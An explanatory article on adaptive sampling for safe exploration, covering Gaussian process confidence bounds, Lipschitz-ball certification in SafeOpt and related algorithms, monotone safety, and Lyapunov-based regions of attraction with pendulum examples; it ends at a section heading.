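# Adaptive Sampling for Safe Exploration: Choosing Where to Collect Data So That a Certified Safe Region Grows Fastest

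## The problem and the tools it needs

Safe exploration is the task of learning by trial which states of a machine, or which settings of an experiment, are safe, without trying an unsafe one. A physician who tunes an implanted spinal stimulator faces this problem, because some stimulation patterns help the patient, others hurt, and the physician can tell them apart only by trying them. Adaptive sampling is the part of the task that concerns where to measure next. The experimenter chooses the measurement that earlier ones suggest will most enlarge the region they can show to be safe.

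One example is a pendulum that a motor holds upright, simulated in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016). The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of half a metre. The motor is weak, so the pendulum cannot recover once it leans more than 30 degrees from the vertical. The designer of the controller does not know that angle and has only a simplified model, which leaves out friction and puts the mass 0.05 kg too low. The safe region computed from this model includes unsafe states. Trusting the model would eventually drop the pendulum, and so would pushing it further until it fell. But the designer does know that the controller works within 5 degrees of upright and at no more than 10 degrees per second, so exploration has to start there and work outwards.

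### Stating the problem

Let x stand for a state or a setting; for the pendulum, x is the angle together with the angular speed. A safety function q gives each x a number, and x is safe when q(x) ≥ 0. The safe set consists of all such points. Nobody knows q at the start. In the formulation of Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, the experimenter can bring the system to a point x_n and take a sample there, a physical measurement

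y_n = q(x_n) + noise,

where the noise averages zero and large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. (For the pendulum the sensors record motion, and the experimenter works out the safety margin from that.) The experimenter also has a seed set, a small region known to be safe before any data come in. The demand is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, q(x_n) ≥ 0 for every n. The single failure probability δ covers the whole run, not each sample separately.

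Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the problem in essentially this form in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, along with the SafeOpt algorithm, which much later work builds on. They wrote the condition as f(x) ≥ h for a threshold h, which is the same as setting q = f − h. This requirement is stricter than what most learning methods guarantee. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that many guarantees hold only after learning has finished, or only on average, and neither kind helps when one violation can wreck the machine.

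There is a trade-off between the size of the certified region (the part of the safe set that the data and assumptions so far show to be safe), the number of samples, and the probability of a violation. A smaller bound δ on that probability requires wider error margins around every prediction, so the same samples certify a smaller region, and certifying a region of a given size takes more samples. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports all three quantities for a two-dimensional benchmark. Over 12 iterations, the certified region grew by about 27.7%, the model's uncertainty fell from 0.177 to 0.052, and no violation occurred. If the iterations were independent, 12 without a violation would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in roughly one iteration out of five. Counting violations over so few iterations therefore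 cannot establish a small δ, which has to be proved from assumptions.

### Why nearby points must behave alike

Without assumptions about q, an experimenter cannot certify any untested point, even if the measurements are noiseless. If q is positive at a thousand measured points, then for any other point, some function matches all the measurements but is negative there. The experimenter cannot distinguish that function from q using the data. Sui and colleagues call this task "hopeless", and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, likewise conclude that no algorithm can succeed at it.

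The experimenter needs a seed set of settings known to be safe, because without one the first sample might be unsafe. The experimenter also needs a reason to believe that a good measurement at one point carries over to its neighbours. Even then, some safe points stay out of reach. If unsafe settings surround an isolated group of safe ones, and the experimenter can get information about that group only by trying something that may be unsafe, no safe method will find it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) states this limit and sets its exploration target accordingly.

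The simplest way to say that neighbours behave alike is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit L on how fast q can change per unit of distance:

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If q is at least 0.6 at some point and L = 2, then every point within a distance of 0.3 is safe. Certified regions are built from such balls. L need not be the smallest number that works, but a larger value shrinks the ball and wastes samples, and the guarantee no longer holds if L is too small. If the noise never exceeds a known size E, one measurement y at x guarantees with certainty that q(x′) ≥ y − E − L‖x − x′‖. Fiedler and colleagues base the safety of their algorithm on just L and E.

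The second form of the assumption uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how far similarity reaches. The kernel equals 1 when the points coincide, about 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and about 0.01 at 3ℓ. Each kernel comes with a family of functions, which one gets by adding up weighted copies of k centred at different points and taking limits of such sums. Mathematicians call the family a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in it has a norm, ‖q‖_k, that is larger for functions that are bigger or rougher by the standard of that kernel. The assumption is that q belongs to the family and that ‖q‖_k ≤ B for a known number B.

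It may not be obvious why a bound on a norm should limit change between neighbours. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, give the reason in a footnote, and written out it reads

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ ‖q‖_k · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

The square root is small when the two points are similar. For the squared exponential kernel it is never more than ‖x − x′‖/ℓ, so the norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ. A Lipschitz bound does not imply a norm bound, because a function with a kink can be Lipschitz, but no function in the squared exponential family has a kink.

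The kernel assumption is therefore stronger, but it can give better guarantees in high dimensions. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that optimization guarantees based only on a Lipschitz constant get worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows, while those for a smooth kernel depend on it much more weakly. The kernel assumption also requires a bound, B, that few people know how to find. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers cannot at present derive B from what they know about a machine, while a Lipschitz constant can come from physics or a detailed simulation. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting B too high makes the method overcautious and setting it too low can make it unsafe.

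*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and instead computes an over-estimate of the norm from data. This objection is fair when only data are available. The steepest slope between two measured points gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the known numerical characterisations of the norm also give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound. Any method that estimates either number from finitely many samples therefore needs a further assumption. Physical knowledge, where it exists, usually concerns slopes and speeds, which makes the Lipschitz constant easier to bound than the norm.

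### From measurements to intervals

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. It treats the values of q at any finite set of points as jointly normal, with the kernel as their covariance. Before any data the prediction is usually zero everywhere. After n samples at x_1, …, x_n, the prediction (the posterior mean) and the squared uncertainty (the posterior variance) at a point x are

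μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ Y_n

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ k_n(x).

The symbols mean the following:

- Y_n is the column of the n measured values.
- k_n(x) is the column of similarities between x and each sampled point, and the raised T turns it into a row.
- K_n is the n-by-n table of similarities among the sampled points themselves.
- σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.
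- k(x, x) is the variance at x before any data, which most authors scale to be at most 1.

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. Samples similar to x get more weight, and the inverse matrix keeps the model from counting near-duplicates twice. The variance is k(x, x) minus a term for what the samples reveal about x. It depends on where the samples lie but not on the measured values Y_n, so a computer can calculate in advance how much uncertainty a planned sample would remove.

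Neither formula requires assuming that q is random. Chowdhury and Gopalan treat q as a fixed function with a bounded norm and use the Gaussian process only as an aid to calculation. This differs from treating q as a random draw from the Gaussian process, because Srinivas and colleagues point out that such a draw almost surely has an infinite norm.

What links the formulas to safety is a theorem. If ‖q‖_k ≤ B and the noise behaves as described, one can choose a factor β_n so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value q(x) lies in the interval

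μ_n(x) ± √β_n · σ_n(x)

for all points x and all n at once. The factor grows with B, with the noise, with the confidence demanded and with the information capacity γ_n, the most that n samples can reveal about the function under the chosen kernel. Because all the intervals hold together, q(x) also lies in their intersection, at no extra cost in probability. Prajapat and colleagues accordingly keep the best bounds found so far:

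l_n(x) = max{ l_{n−1}(x), μ_n(x) − √β_n σ_n(x) }

u_n(x) = min{ u_{n−1}(x), μ_n(x) + √β_n σ_n(x) }.

The lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises, so a certified point stays certified. The width w_n(x) = u_n(x) − l_n(x) measures the remaining uncertainty at x. On the seed set, the lower bound can start at zero.

For example, suppose we take one sample and measure a value of 0.8, with a squared exponential kernel, a noise variance of 0.01 and, for simplicity, √β_n = 2. At the sampled point, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the lower bound is about 0.59 and the point is safe. One length scale away, the mean falls to 0.48 and the standard deviation rises to 0.80. The interval there runs from −1.11 to 2.08, so that point could be safe or unsafe. The lower bound reaches zero about 0.37 length scales from the sample, so only points within that distance are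 certified safe.

Such intervals can also be computed without a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process requires a matrix inverse, so its computation time grows with the cube of the number of samples, which is awkward for a planetary rover with a small computer. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ of x. The error margin is Lλ, which bounds the change in q across that radius, plus a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate. The method needs only a Lipschitz constant, and on a fixed grid of states each update takes constant time. However, taking more samples does not reduce Lλ. The rover can reduce it only by shrinking the radius, which leaves fewer measurements to average.

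### What is safe and what might be

The two bounds sort all points into groups. The pessimistic set contains the points that are safe according to the lower bound, and the optimistic set contains those that the upper bound has not yet ruled out:

pessimistic set = { x : l_n(x) ≥ 0 }

optimistic set = { x : u_n(x) ≥ 0 }.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true safe set contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic set. The pessimistic set is the simplest form of the certified region. After the single sample above, the point one length scale away is only in the optimistic set. Exploration means sampling inside the pessimistic set to determine which of the points that are only in the optimistic set can be added to the pessimistic set and which should be ruled out as unsafe.

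Finitely many noisy samples cannot determine q exactly, so the problem also needs a tolerance ε. Prajapat and colleagues compare the pessimistic set with the points where u_n(x) − ε ≥ 0, and stop once w_n(x) is below ε throughout the certified region. For a machine that has to travel between points, Murali and colleagues also require that it can reach each certified state and return from it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* extends the pair of sets to whole control policies. A policy is in the pessimistic set if it is safe under every model of the system that the data still allow, and in the optimistic set if it is safe under at least one of them.

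### Samples and check points

A region contains infinitely many points, but a computer can evaluate l_n at only finitely many. The points where it evaluates the learned model to test a safety condition are called check points. Evaluating the model at a check point takes computing time but carries no risk, while collecting a sample requires an experiment and may break something.

Berkenkamp and colleagues clearly separate the two. They lay a grid of spacing τ over the state space and require the safety condition to hold at every grid point with a margin of Lτ, so that the Lipschitz constant L guarantees safety between the points as well. A finer grid reduces that margin and more samples narrow the intervals, but neither substitutes for the other. No grid, however fine, will certify a point whose interval still reaches below zero. Finer grids also quickly increase the computation, because halving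 the spacing multiplies the number of points to check by 4 in the pendulum's two dimensions and by 64 in six.

The literature uses "sampling" both for choosing points at which to check a proof and for choosing experiments to run. In *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016), the samples are check points that cover the state space. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), "safe sampling" means choosing the next real experiment, the most uncertain one among those expected to stay safe and end where the system can start again. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, sample to verify stability, but they query the system itself rather than a learned model. They cite earlier work that used 9 million evenly spaced samples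 to prove one two-dimensional oscillator stable. By placing samples only where the proof needs them, they need, at best, less than 0.01% as many. However, their method doesn't restrict queries to a safe region, so this reduction applies to verification and not to experiments under risk.

"Adaptive sampling" is just as ambiguous. *An Active Parameter Learning Approach to The Identification of Safe Regions* (2024) uses the term for methods that choose real measurements one after another. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, use it for the placement of check points, which are sparse where the safety margin is large and dense where it is small. To take physical measurements, their simulated quadrotor flies to the most uncertain state in the certified region. The adaptive sampling in the paper's abstract therefore saves computation,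 while the number of flights depends on the rule for choosing which state to measure.

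## How safe regions around samples are joined

A lower bound above zero certifies more than the point at which the experimenter computed it. Suppose l_n(x) > 0 and q changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then for any other point x′,

q(x′) ≥ q(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ l_n(x) − L‖x − x′‖.

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, and the second uses the fact that q(x) is no smaller than its lower bound. The last expression is at least zero whenever

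‖x − x′‖ ≤ l_n(x) / L,

so every point within that distance of x is safe. These points form the certified ball around x. If L is right, the ball adds nothing to the failure probability δ, because the intervals already hold at all points together.

The balls are large where q is large, but there they mostly cover points that are already certified. The safe set can only grow at its edge, where q is close to zero and the balls are small.

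Many machines have more than one safety condition. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives the example of a robot controller that follows its target closely on average but overshoots and exceeds the motors' limits. The paper gives each condition its own safety function and bounds. A point is certified only if it passes every condition, so the safe region around a sample extends only as far as the smallest of the conditions' radii.

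### The union rule

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, builds its certified region by taking the union of such balls. Write S_0 for the seed set and S_n for the certified region after n samples. The update is

S_n = ⋃ { x′ : l_n(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 }, with the union taken over all x in S_{n−1}.

Every point certified so far is the centre of a ball, including points that nobody has sampled. An unsampled point can serve as a centre because the Gaussian process gives a lower bound everywhere, and a sample at one point also raises the lower bound at its neighbours. The region can grow without a new sample, since points added in one update serve as centres in the next.

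A point stays in the region only if some ball still covers it after the update. The raw intervals μ_n(x) ± √β_n · σ_n(x) don't guarantee this. The factor β_n grows with the number of samples, and an unluckily low measurement pulls the mean down, so the raw lower bound at a point can fall from one sample to the next. The ball around that point would then shrink, and a robot near its edge would be on ground that is no longer certified, although the ground has not changed.

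Sui and colleagues avoid this by intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones, as in the formulas for l_n and u_n above. No ball then shrinks. The lower bound on the seed set starts at zero, so each seed point always has a ball of radius at least zero. By induction, S_n contains S_{n−1}. Recent work such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still uses this intersection.

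*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gets the same result by adding S_{n−1} to the union explicitly. Its own algorithm, LoSBO, needs this, because each update uses only the newest measurement y_n, taken at x_n, and the noise limit E:

S_n = S_{n−1} ∪ { x′ : y_n − E − L‖x_n − x′‖ ≥ 0 }.

LoSBO uses only the sampled points as centres. Its Gaussian process helps choose the next sample but has no part in certification, so a poor model can slow LoSBO down without making it unsafe. The same paper notes that any continuous, strictly increasing function of distance that starts at zero can replace the term L‖x − x′‖. This covers functions that are too steep over very short distances to have a Lipschitz constant.

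Because the region never shrinks, wrongly certified points stay in it. If one interval misses q and sets l_n(x) too high, no later sample can lower it. The experimenter may still detect an error, because if the new interval at some point does not overlap the earlier ones, at least one of the intervals is wrong.

### A worked example on a line

Suppose q(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x for x ≥ 0, so the true edge of the safe set is at 1.2. The experimenter does not know this formula, but knows that 0 is safe, has a value for L, and takes noise-free measurements. They always sample at the current edge of the certified region.

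If the edge is a distance d short of 1.2, the value measured there is 0.5d. The ball around that point has radius 0.5d/L, so the edge moves forward by that much, and each sample multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.5/L. With L = 2, each sample covers a quarter of the remaining distance. The first sample, at 0, gives 0.6 and moves the edge to 0.3. The second gives 0.45 and moves it to 0.525, and the third moves it to about 0.69.

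| L | Share of the remaining distance covered per sample | Samples to come within 0.1 of the edge | Samples to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the true slope) | all of it | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 19 | 36 |

Doubling L roughly doubles the number of samples, but the experimenter can still get as close to the true edge as they like.

Understating L can lead the experimenter to certify unsafe points as safe. With L = 0.4, the first ball has a radius of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the experimenter certifies everything up to 1.5. But q(1.5) = −0.15, so the next sample, taken at the edge of that region, is unsafe. The first measurement was exact, so the experimenter could not have detected the error from the data before taking that sample.

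In this example the margin falls steadily to zero, but growth is slower when the margin is thin over a long stretch. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2023) sketches a function that flattens out close to the threshold. Say the margin there is 2ε and the experimenter knows each value to within ε/2. The lower bound on the margin is then between ε and 2ε, so each ball moves the edge forward by between ε/L and 2ε/L. With ε = 0.05 and L = 2, crossing a stretch of length 1 means sampling at 20 to 40 different places, possibly several times at each to average out the noise.

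### How far any learner can get

Sui and colleagues use the tolerance ε to define the largest region worth hoping for. Their one-step reachability operator takes a set S and adds every point that a learner could certify after learning q on S to within ε:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : q(x′) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some x′ in S }.

Applying the operator to the seed set once gives the points reachable after one round of learning, applying it twice gives those reachable after two rounds, and so on. The limit of this process is the closure, written R̄_ε(S_0).

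On the line, with ε = 0.05 and L = 2, the first application reaches 0.275 instead of 0.3. The steps stop at x = 1.1, where q(x) = ε, because the margin there no longer exceeds the error. They therefore never reach the last 0.1 before the true edge. A larger L would slow the approach but not change where it ends.

No such learner can certify any point beyond the closure. Consider a function that equals q − ε on the closure, or zero where q − ε would be negative, and that falls as steeply as L allows outside it. It respects the Lipschitz constant and differs from q by at most ε at every point the learner could safely have measured. A learner who knows q only to within ε therefore cannot rule out this function, which is negative beyond the closure. Sui and colleagues also show that SafeOpt's certified region contains the whole closure, R̄_ε(S_0), once the widths w_n among the points that could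 enlarge the region have fallen below ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the region also stays inside R̄_0(S_0), the closure for a learner without error. On the line, SafeOpt would therefore end somewhere between 1.1 and 1.2.

The limit applies to learners who know nothing about q except L. A learner who knew that q was a straight line could measure it at 0 and at 0.3 and calculate the edge exactly. Losalka and Scarlett discuss a method of this kind, which Amani and colleagues proposed in 2021. It samples only within the seed set until it can estimate the whole function. This works for linear and polynomial kernels but fails for the Matérn kernel, a common choice for less smooth functions. That kernel's family includes functions with isolated bumps, so q could be flat throughout the seed set and have safe and unsafe bumps elsewhere that the samples would not reveal.

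### Safe areas behind an unsafe gap

Certified balls cannot cross an unsafe gap, however narrow. Let u be an unsafe point, so that q(u) < 0. For any other point x, the Lipschitz constant gives q(x) ≤ q(u) + L‖x − u‖ < L‖x − u‖. The radius q(x)/L is therefore smaller than the distance from x to u, so no ball contains u. On a line, a ball is an interval, so a ball centred on one side of u cannot contain any point on the other side. If q dipped below zero only between 1.2 and 1.25, an experimenter starting from 0 would never get past 1.2. In two or more dimensions, the balls can go around an unsafe area only if there is a safe corridor.

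For this reason, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig aim for the best setting that can be safely reached from the seed set and do not promise the best safe setting overall. An engineer who suspects a second safe area has to supply a seed point inside it or some other information. In some machines, a backup controller can step in before harm is done, so the experimenter can test settings that may be unsafe. Losalka and Scarlett note that this does not help with drugs, because nobody can take back a dose once the patient has had it.

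### Certifying by the lower bound alone

The experimenter can also leave out L and certify exactly the points where l_n(x) ≥ 0, which is the pessimistic set. Sui and colleagues describe this as a variant of SafeOpt. They first relax the test so that a point x′ passes if either l_n(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some certified x or l_n(x′) ≥ 0, then set L to infinity, which removes the first option. They warn that their guarantee on the number of samples gets worse, but say the variant expands more aggressively and sometimes performs better.

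*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes confidence bounds as the most popular way to identify the safe set. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) certifies a setting when the lower confidence bound of every safety function is above that function's threshold. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies an equivalent test in a continuous space, without keeping a list of certified states from which to measure distances. It observes that with a well-chosen length scale, the region grows much as it would with a Lipschitz constant.

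Whether the lower bound alone or the balls around the samples certify more depends on L and on where the samples lie. In the single-sample example, the lower bound alone certified points up to 0.37 length scales away. The lower bound at the sample was about 0.59, which gives a ball of radius 0.59/L. This ball reaches further whenever L is below about 1.6 per length scale. It can do so even when L comes from the kernel assumption itself. If the norm bound B is 1, then L = 1 per length scale and the ball has a radius of 0.59 length scales. The lower bound alone certifies less here because the factor √β_n also has to allow for noise and for every point at once.

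With several samples, the Gaussian process can instead certify a larger region than LoSBO. Suppose the seed set consists of two points one length scale apart, each with a measurement of 0.8. The Gaussian process combines both measurements, so its lower bound halfway between the points is about 0.49, and it certifies the whole stretch between them. LoSBO uses each measurement separately. With E = 0.2 and L = 1.6 per length scale, its ball around each point has a radius of 0.375 length scales, which leaves the middle quarter of the stretch uncertified.

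There is no need to choose. Prajapat and colleagues place a ball around every point z with l_n(z) ≥ 0, whether or not an earlier update had certified it:

{ x : l_n(z) − L‖x − z‖ ≥ 0 for some z }.

This set contains the pessimistic set, since one can take z = x. If L is valid, the set also lies inside the true safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Using a trustworthy L therefore has no drawback except the added computing time.

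Leaving out L means one fewer number to get wrong, but safety then depends entirely on β_n, which most applications simply set to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. Fiedler and colleagues illustrate a case in which the intervals are too narrow and the lower bound certifies unsafe points, while LoSBO's balls remain safe. SafeOpt's union rule would not have prevented the error, because its balls start from the same lower bounds.

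Geometry does not prevent the lower bound alone from crossing a gap, because the test at x′ does not depend on a chain of balls. Far from all samples, however, the prediction returns to zero and the standard deviation to its original value, so the lower bound becomes negative. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem to this effect for kernels under which similarity fades with distance, giving a radius around the samples beyond which the model's probability of safety cannot reach the required level.

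Li and colleagues give the example of a function on a line with two safe areas more than 0.7 apart. With ten samples in the first area, a noise variance of 0.01, a learned length scale of about 0.126 and √β_n = 2, the radius is about 0.56, which is too small to reach the second area. The theorem does not prove that the second area stays out of reach, because the radius grows with the number of samples. By the same formula, the radius would pass 0.7 at about 80 samples if the length scale stayed the same. But the formula describes the most favourable case for the explorer, and when they added samples in the first area, the certified region hardly changed.

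Adding data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier machine of the same type, made it possible to reach the second area. A joint model learned how the two tasks were related and gave predictions with low uncertainty for the second area before anyone had sampled there. The safety of those samples depends on the relation also holding in the second area, which nobody can check beforehand without risking an unsafe sample.

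### When safety changes in one direction

Sometimes the experimenter knows that turning one particular setting up can only make things less safe. Higher doses of many drugs are more toxic, and a robot that performs a task faster is more likely to come to harm. Losalka and Scarlett use this knowledge in an algorithm called M-SafeUCB. They split each point into a safety variable s between 0 and 1 and the remaining variables x. They assume that for every x the margin q(s, x) never increases as s goes up, and that s = 0 is safe for every x. (In their paper a point is safe when a function f is at most h, which is the same as setting q = h − f.)

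If l_n(s, x) ≥ 0, then every point (s′, x) with s′ ≤ s is also safe. One lower bound therefore certifies a whole column of points, however long, without a Lipschitz constant. The certified region can be described by one number for each x, the highest s at which l_n(s, x) ≥ 0. The algorithm does not have to calculate which certified points might enlarge the region, a step that made SafeOpt require more than ten times as much computation in some experiments.

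Monotonicity extends safety only from higher values of s to lower ones. To certify higher values, the experimenter still relies on the Gaussian process's lower bound just beyond the highest certified s. On the line in the worked example, if q were known to decrease, a safe sample would certify everything to its left and nothing to its right.

Monotonicity does remove the problem of gaps. If (s, x) is safe, so is every point between it and (0, x), which is already in the seed set. With continuity, this makes every safe point reachable. Losalka and Scarlett prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any safe point missing from the final region has a margin of at most ε, where ε tends to zero for common kernels as the samples accumulate. SafeOpt's guarantee is weaker here because a safe point behind a gap can be missing even if its margin is large.

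One test of M-SafeUCB was a simulated clinical trial in which toxicity depended on dose d and age a, both rescaled, through the formula 1/(1 + exp(−5da)). The highest permitted toxicity was 0.9, so the highest safe dose was about 0.44/a, or 0.44 for a = 1 and 0.22 for a = 2. M-SafeUCB found this boundary almost exactly without trying an unsafe dose, though √β_n was fixed at 5 by hand. SafeOpt and a simpler rule were roughly as good at finding the safe region, so the gain on this problem was in simplicity and computing time.

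Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, extend the method to optimize a quantity that is separate from safety and need not be monotone. For example, the effect of a drug combination may peak at a moderate dose while toxicity keeps rising. They also note that an ordinary seed set can replace the assumption that s = 0 is always safe, but the guarantee then again covers only the reachable part.

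That assumption is the hardest to satisfy. To test M-SafeUCB on a pendulum, Losalka and Scarlett let s be the torque of an initial push and counted swinging past the upright position as unsafe. They also restricted the starting angles so that the pendulum could not swing that far without a push, which made s = 0 safe by design. The pendulum that a motor has to hold upright has no such setting, because it falls when the motor is off.

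## From safe points to a region the system does not leave

Unlike a drug dose or a controller setting, a system's state does not stay where the experimenter puts it. If the safety test for the pendulum that cannot recover beyond 30 degrees checks only whether the angle is below 30 degrees, a pendulum leaning 20 degrees and swinging outwards at 200 degrees per second passes, but it exceeds the limit about a twentieth of a second later. The pendulum can therefore leave a union of certified balls even when every point in the union passes the test.

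It would be better to test whether some measure of energy is falling at x. Energy would then fall at every point of the union, but the system could still cross the edge of the union into states that nobody has checked. The experimenter needs an invariant set, meaning a set that a trajectory starting inside it never leaves.

### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Its level set for a number c contains all states with V(x) ≤ c. If V decreases along the motion at every point of this set except the resting point, no trajectory can leave the set, because V would have to rise above c. Every trajectory that starts in the set also converges to the resting point, so the whole set lies in the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the controller brings the system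 back to rest.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to turn pointwise bounds into a region. They write the motion under a given controller as ẋ = f(x) + g(x), where f is the designer's model and g is its unknown error. Subtracting f(x) from the measured ẋ gives a noisy measurement of g, to which they fit a Gaussian process. The rate of change of V is

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)).

Only g is uncertain, and V̇ depends on it linearly, so the Gaussian process for g also gives a mean and a standard deviation for V̇. Set q(x) = −V̇(x), so that a positive q means falling energy. In one dimension, the lower bound is

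l_n(x) = −V′(x) · (f(x) + μ_n(x)) − √β_n · |V′(x)| · σ_n(x).

The slope V′ multiplies the uncertainty. If V is quadratic, the slope grows with distance from rest, so the same model error widens the interval more at the edge than near the centre.

A computer then evaluates l_n on a grid of check points with spacing τ and requires

l_n(x) > Lτ,

which is the same as requiring the upper bound on V̇ to lie below −Lτ. Here L is a Lipschitz constant for V̇:

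L = F · L_∂V + L_V · (L_f + L_g).

F is the highest speed of the system, L_V is the steepest slope of V, and L_∂V is the fastest rate at which the slope of V changes. L_f and L_g are Lipschitz constants for f and g. V̇ can differ between neighbouring points because the slope of V changes or because the motion changes, and each of the two terms accounts for one of these effects.

The last step is to use a binary search to quickly find the largest c_n for which every grid point with V(x) ≤ c_n passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the level set for c_n lies in the region of attraction. This level set and the seed set together form the new certified region.

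The system ẋ = −x + x³ shows how the grid and the model's uncertainty each limit the result. It returns to 0 if it starts between −1 and 1 and diverges if it starts outside that interval. With V(x) = x², the rate of change is V̇(x) = −2x²(1 − x²), and L = 4 is large enough between −1 and 1. A grid with τ = 0.01 therefore requires a margin of Lτ = 0.04. With a perfect model, the check points between about 0.14 and 0.99 would pass. With a model that predicts ẋ correctly but has an error margin of 0.1, only those between about 0.21 and 0.93 pass. A grid ten times finer moves the outer limit to 0.94, but no grid can move it past 0.946 unless more samples reduce the error margin.

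Check points very close to 0 fail on any grid, because V̇ goes to zero there but the required margin does not. Near 0, the designer has to rely on the seed set, where V is assumed to decrease.

The level-set rule can exclude many points that passed their checks. Because V = x² is symmetric, a single failing check point at −0.5 would cap the region at 0.5 on both sides, even if every check point up to 0.93 on the right had passed. One way to avoid this is to change V. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trains a neural network as the Lyapunov function, so that its level sets bend around failing grid points. A grid point counts towards the region only if every grid point with an equal or lower value of V passes, and the training aims to maximise the number of points that count.

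Berkenkamp and colleagues also describe a variant that starts from the union of balls, each shrunk by τ to leave the margin that the grid requires. The algorithm keeps only the largest level set that fits inside the union, and only states in that level set may serve as centres in the next round. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after finitely many samples, this variant's region is at least as large as one that a learner could certify by the same steps if it knew V̇ to within ε. The limit from the previous section therefore also applies to moving systems, except that the region is now a level set.

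### The pendulum, with a given and a learned controller

For the simulated pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues computed a standard feedback controller and its quadratic Lyapunov function from the simplified model. The function's level sets are ellipses in the plane of angle and angular speed. Exploration started within 5 degrees of upright. The grid spacing was τ = 0.002, and the algorithm took 100 samples, each at the most uncertain state in the certified region.

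The learned region stayed inside the true region but did not fill it, whereas the region computed from the simplified model alone extended outside. The paper attributes the unfilled part to the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce. The fit to the true region is good evidence that the method works in two dimensions. It is little evidence about higher-dimensional systems, because a grid with spacing 0.002 has about 250,000 points on a unit square and about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on a six-dimensional unit cube.

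A fixed controller also limits the region, however many samples the experimenter takes. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the controller change as well. They work in discrete time steps, so that the experimenter only has to measure states and not their rates of change. For a state x and an action a, the Gaussian process gives an upper bound on the value of V at the next state. The controller π passes at x if, with a = π(x), this bound is below

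V(x) − L_Δ τ, where L_Δ = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_V.

L_f is now a Lipschitz constant for the step from one state to the next, and L_π limits how fast the controller's action can change as the state varies. A controller whose action changes sharply with the state has a large L_π and needs a finer grid.

Ideally, the computer would search over all controllers and levels c together for the pair with the largest certified level set. This search is intractable, so the practical algorithm first trains a neural network to control the pendulum efficiently, with a penalty wherever the bound on V is too high, and then computes the largest certified level set for the trained network. If this set is smaller than the previous one, the experimenter can go back to the previous controller, whose certificate still holds.

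An experimental action has to meet a weaker condition than the controller's own actions. It may raise V, as long as the next state stays inside the certified level set according to the upper bound. The controller then takes over and brings the system back. The experimenter can therefore learn about actions that the present controller would never take, and use the results to build a better one.

In the simulation, the controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 data points, the certified region was larger than the initial controller's and still inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell, and the new controller performed much better than the initial one. The method still ran its test on a uniform grid, and the paper says that systems with more dimensions would need adaptive grids.

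### Barrier certificates

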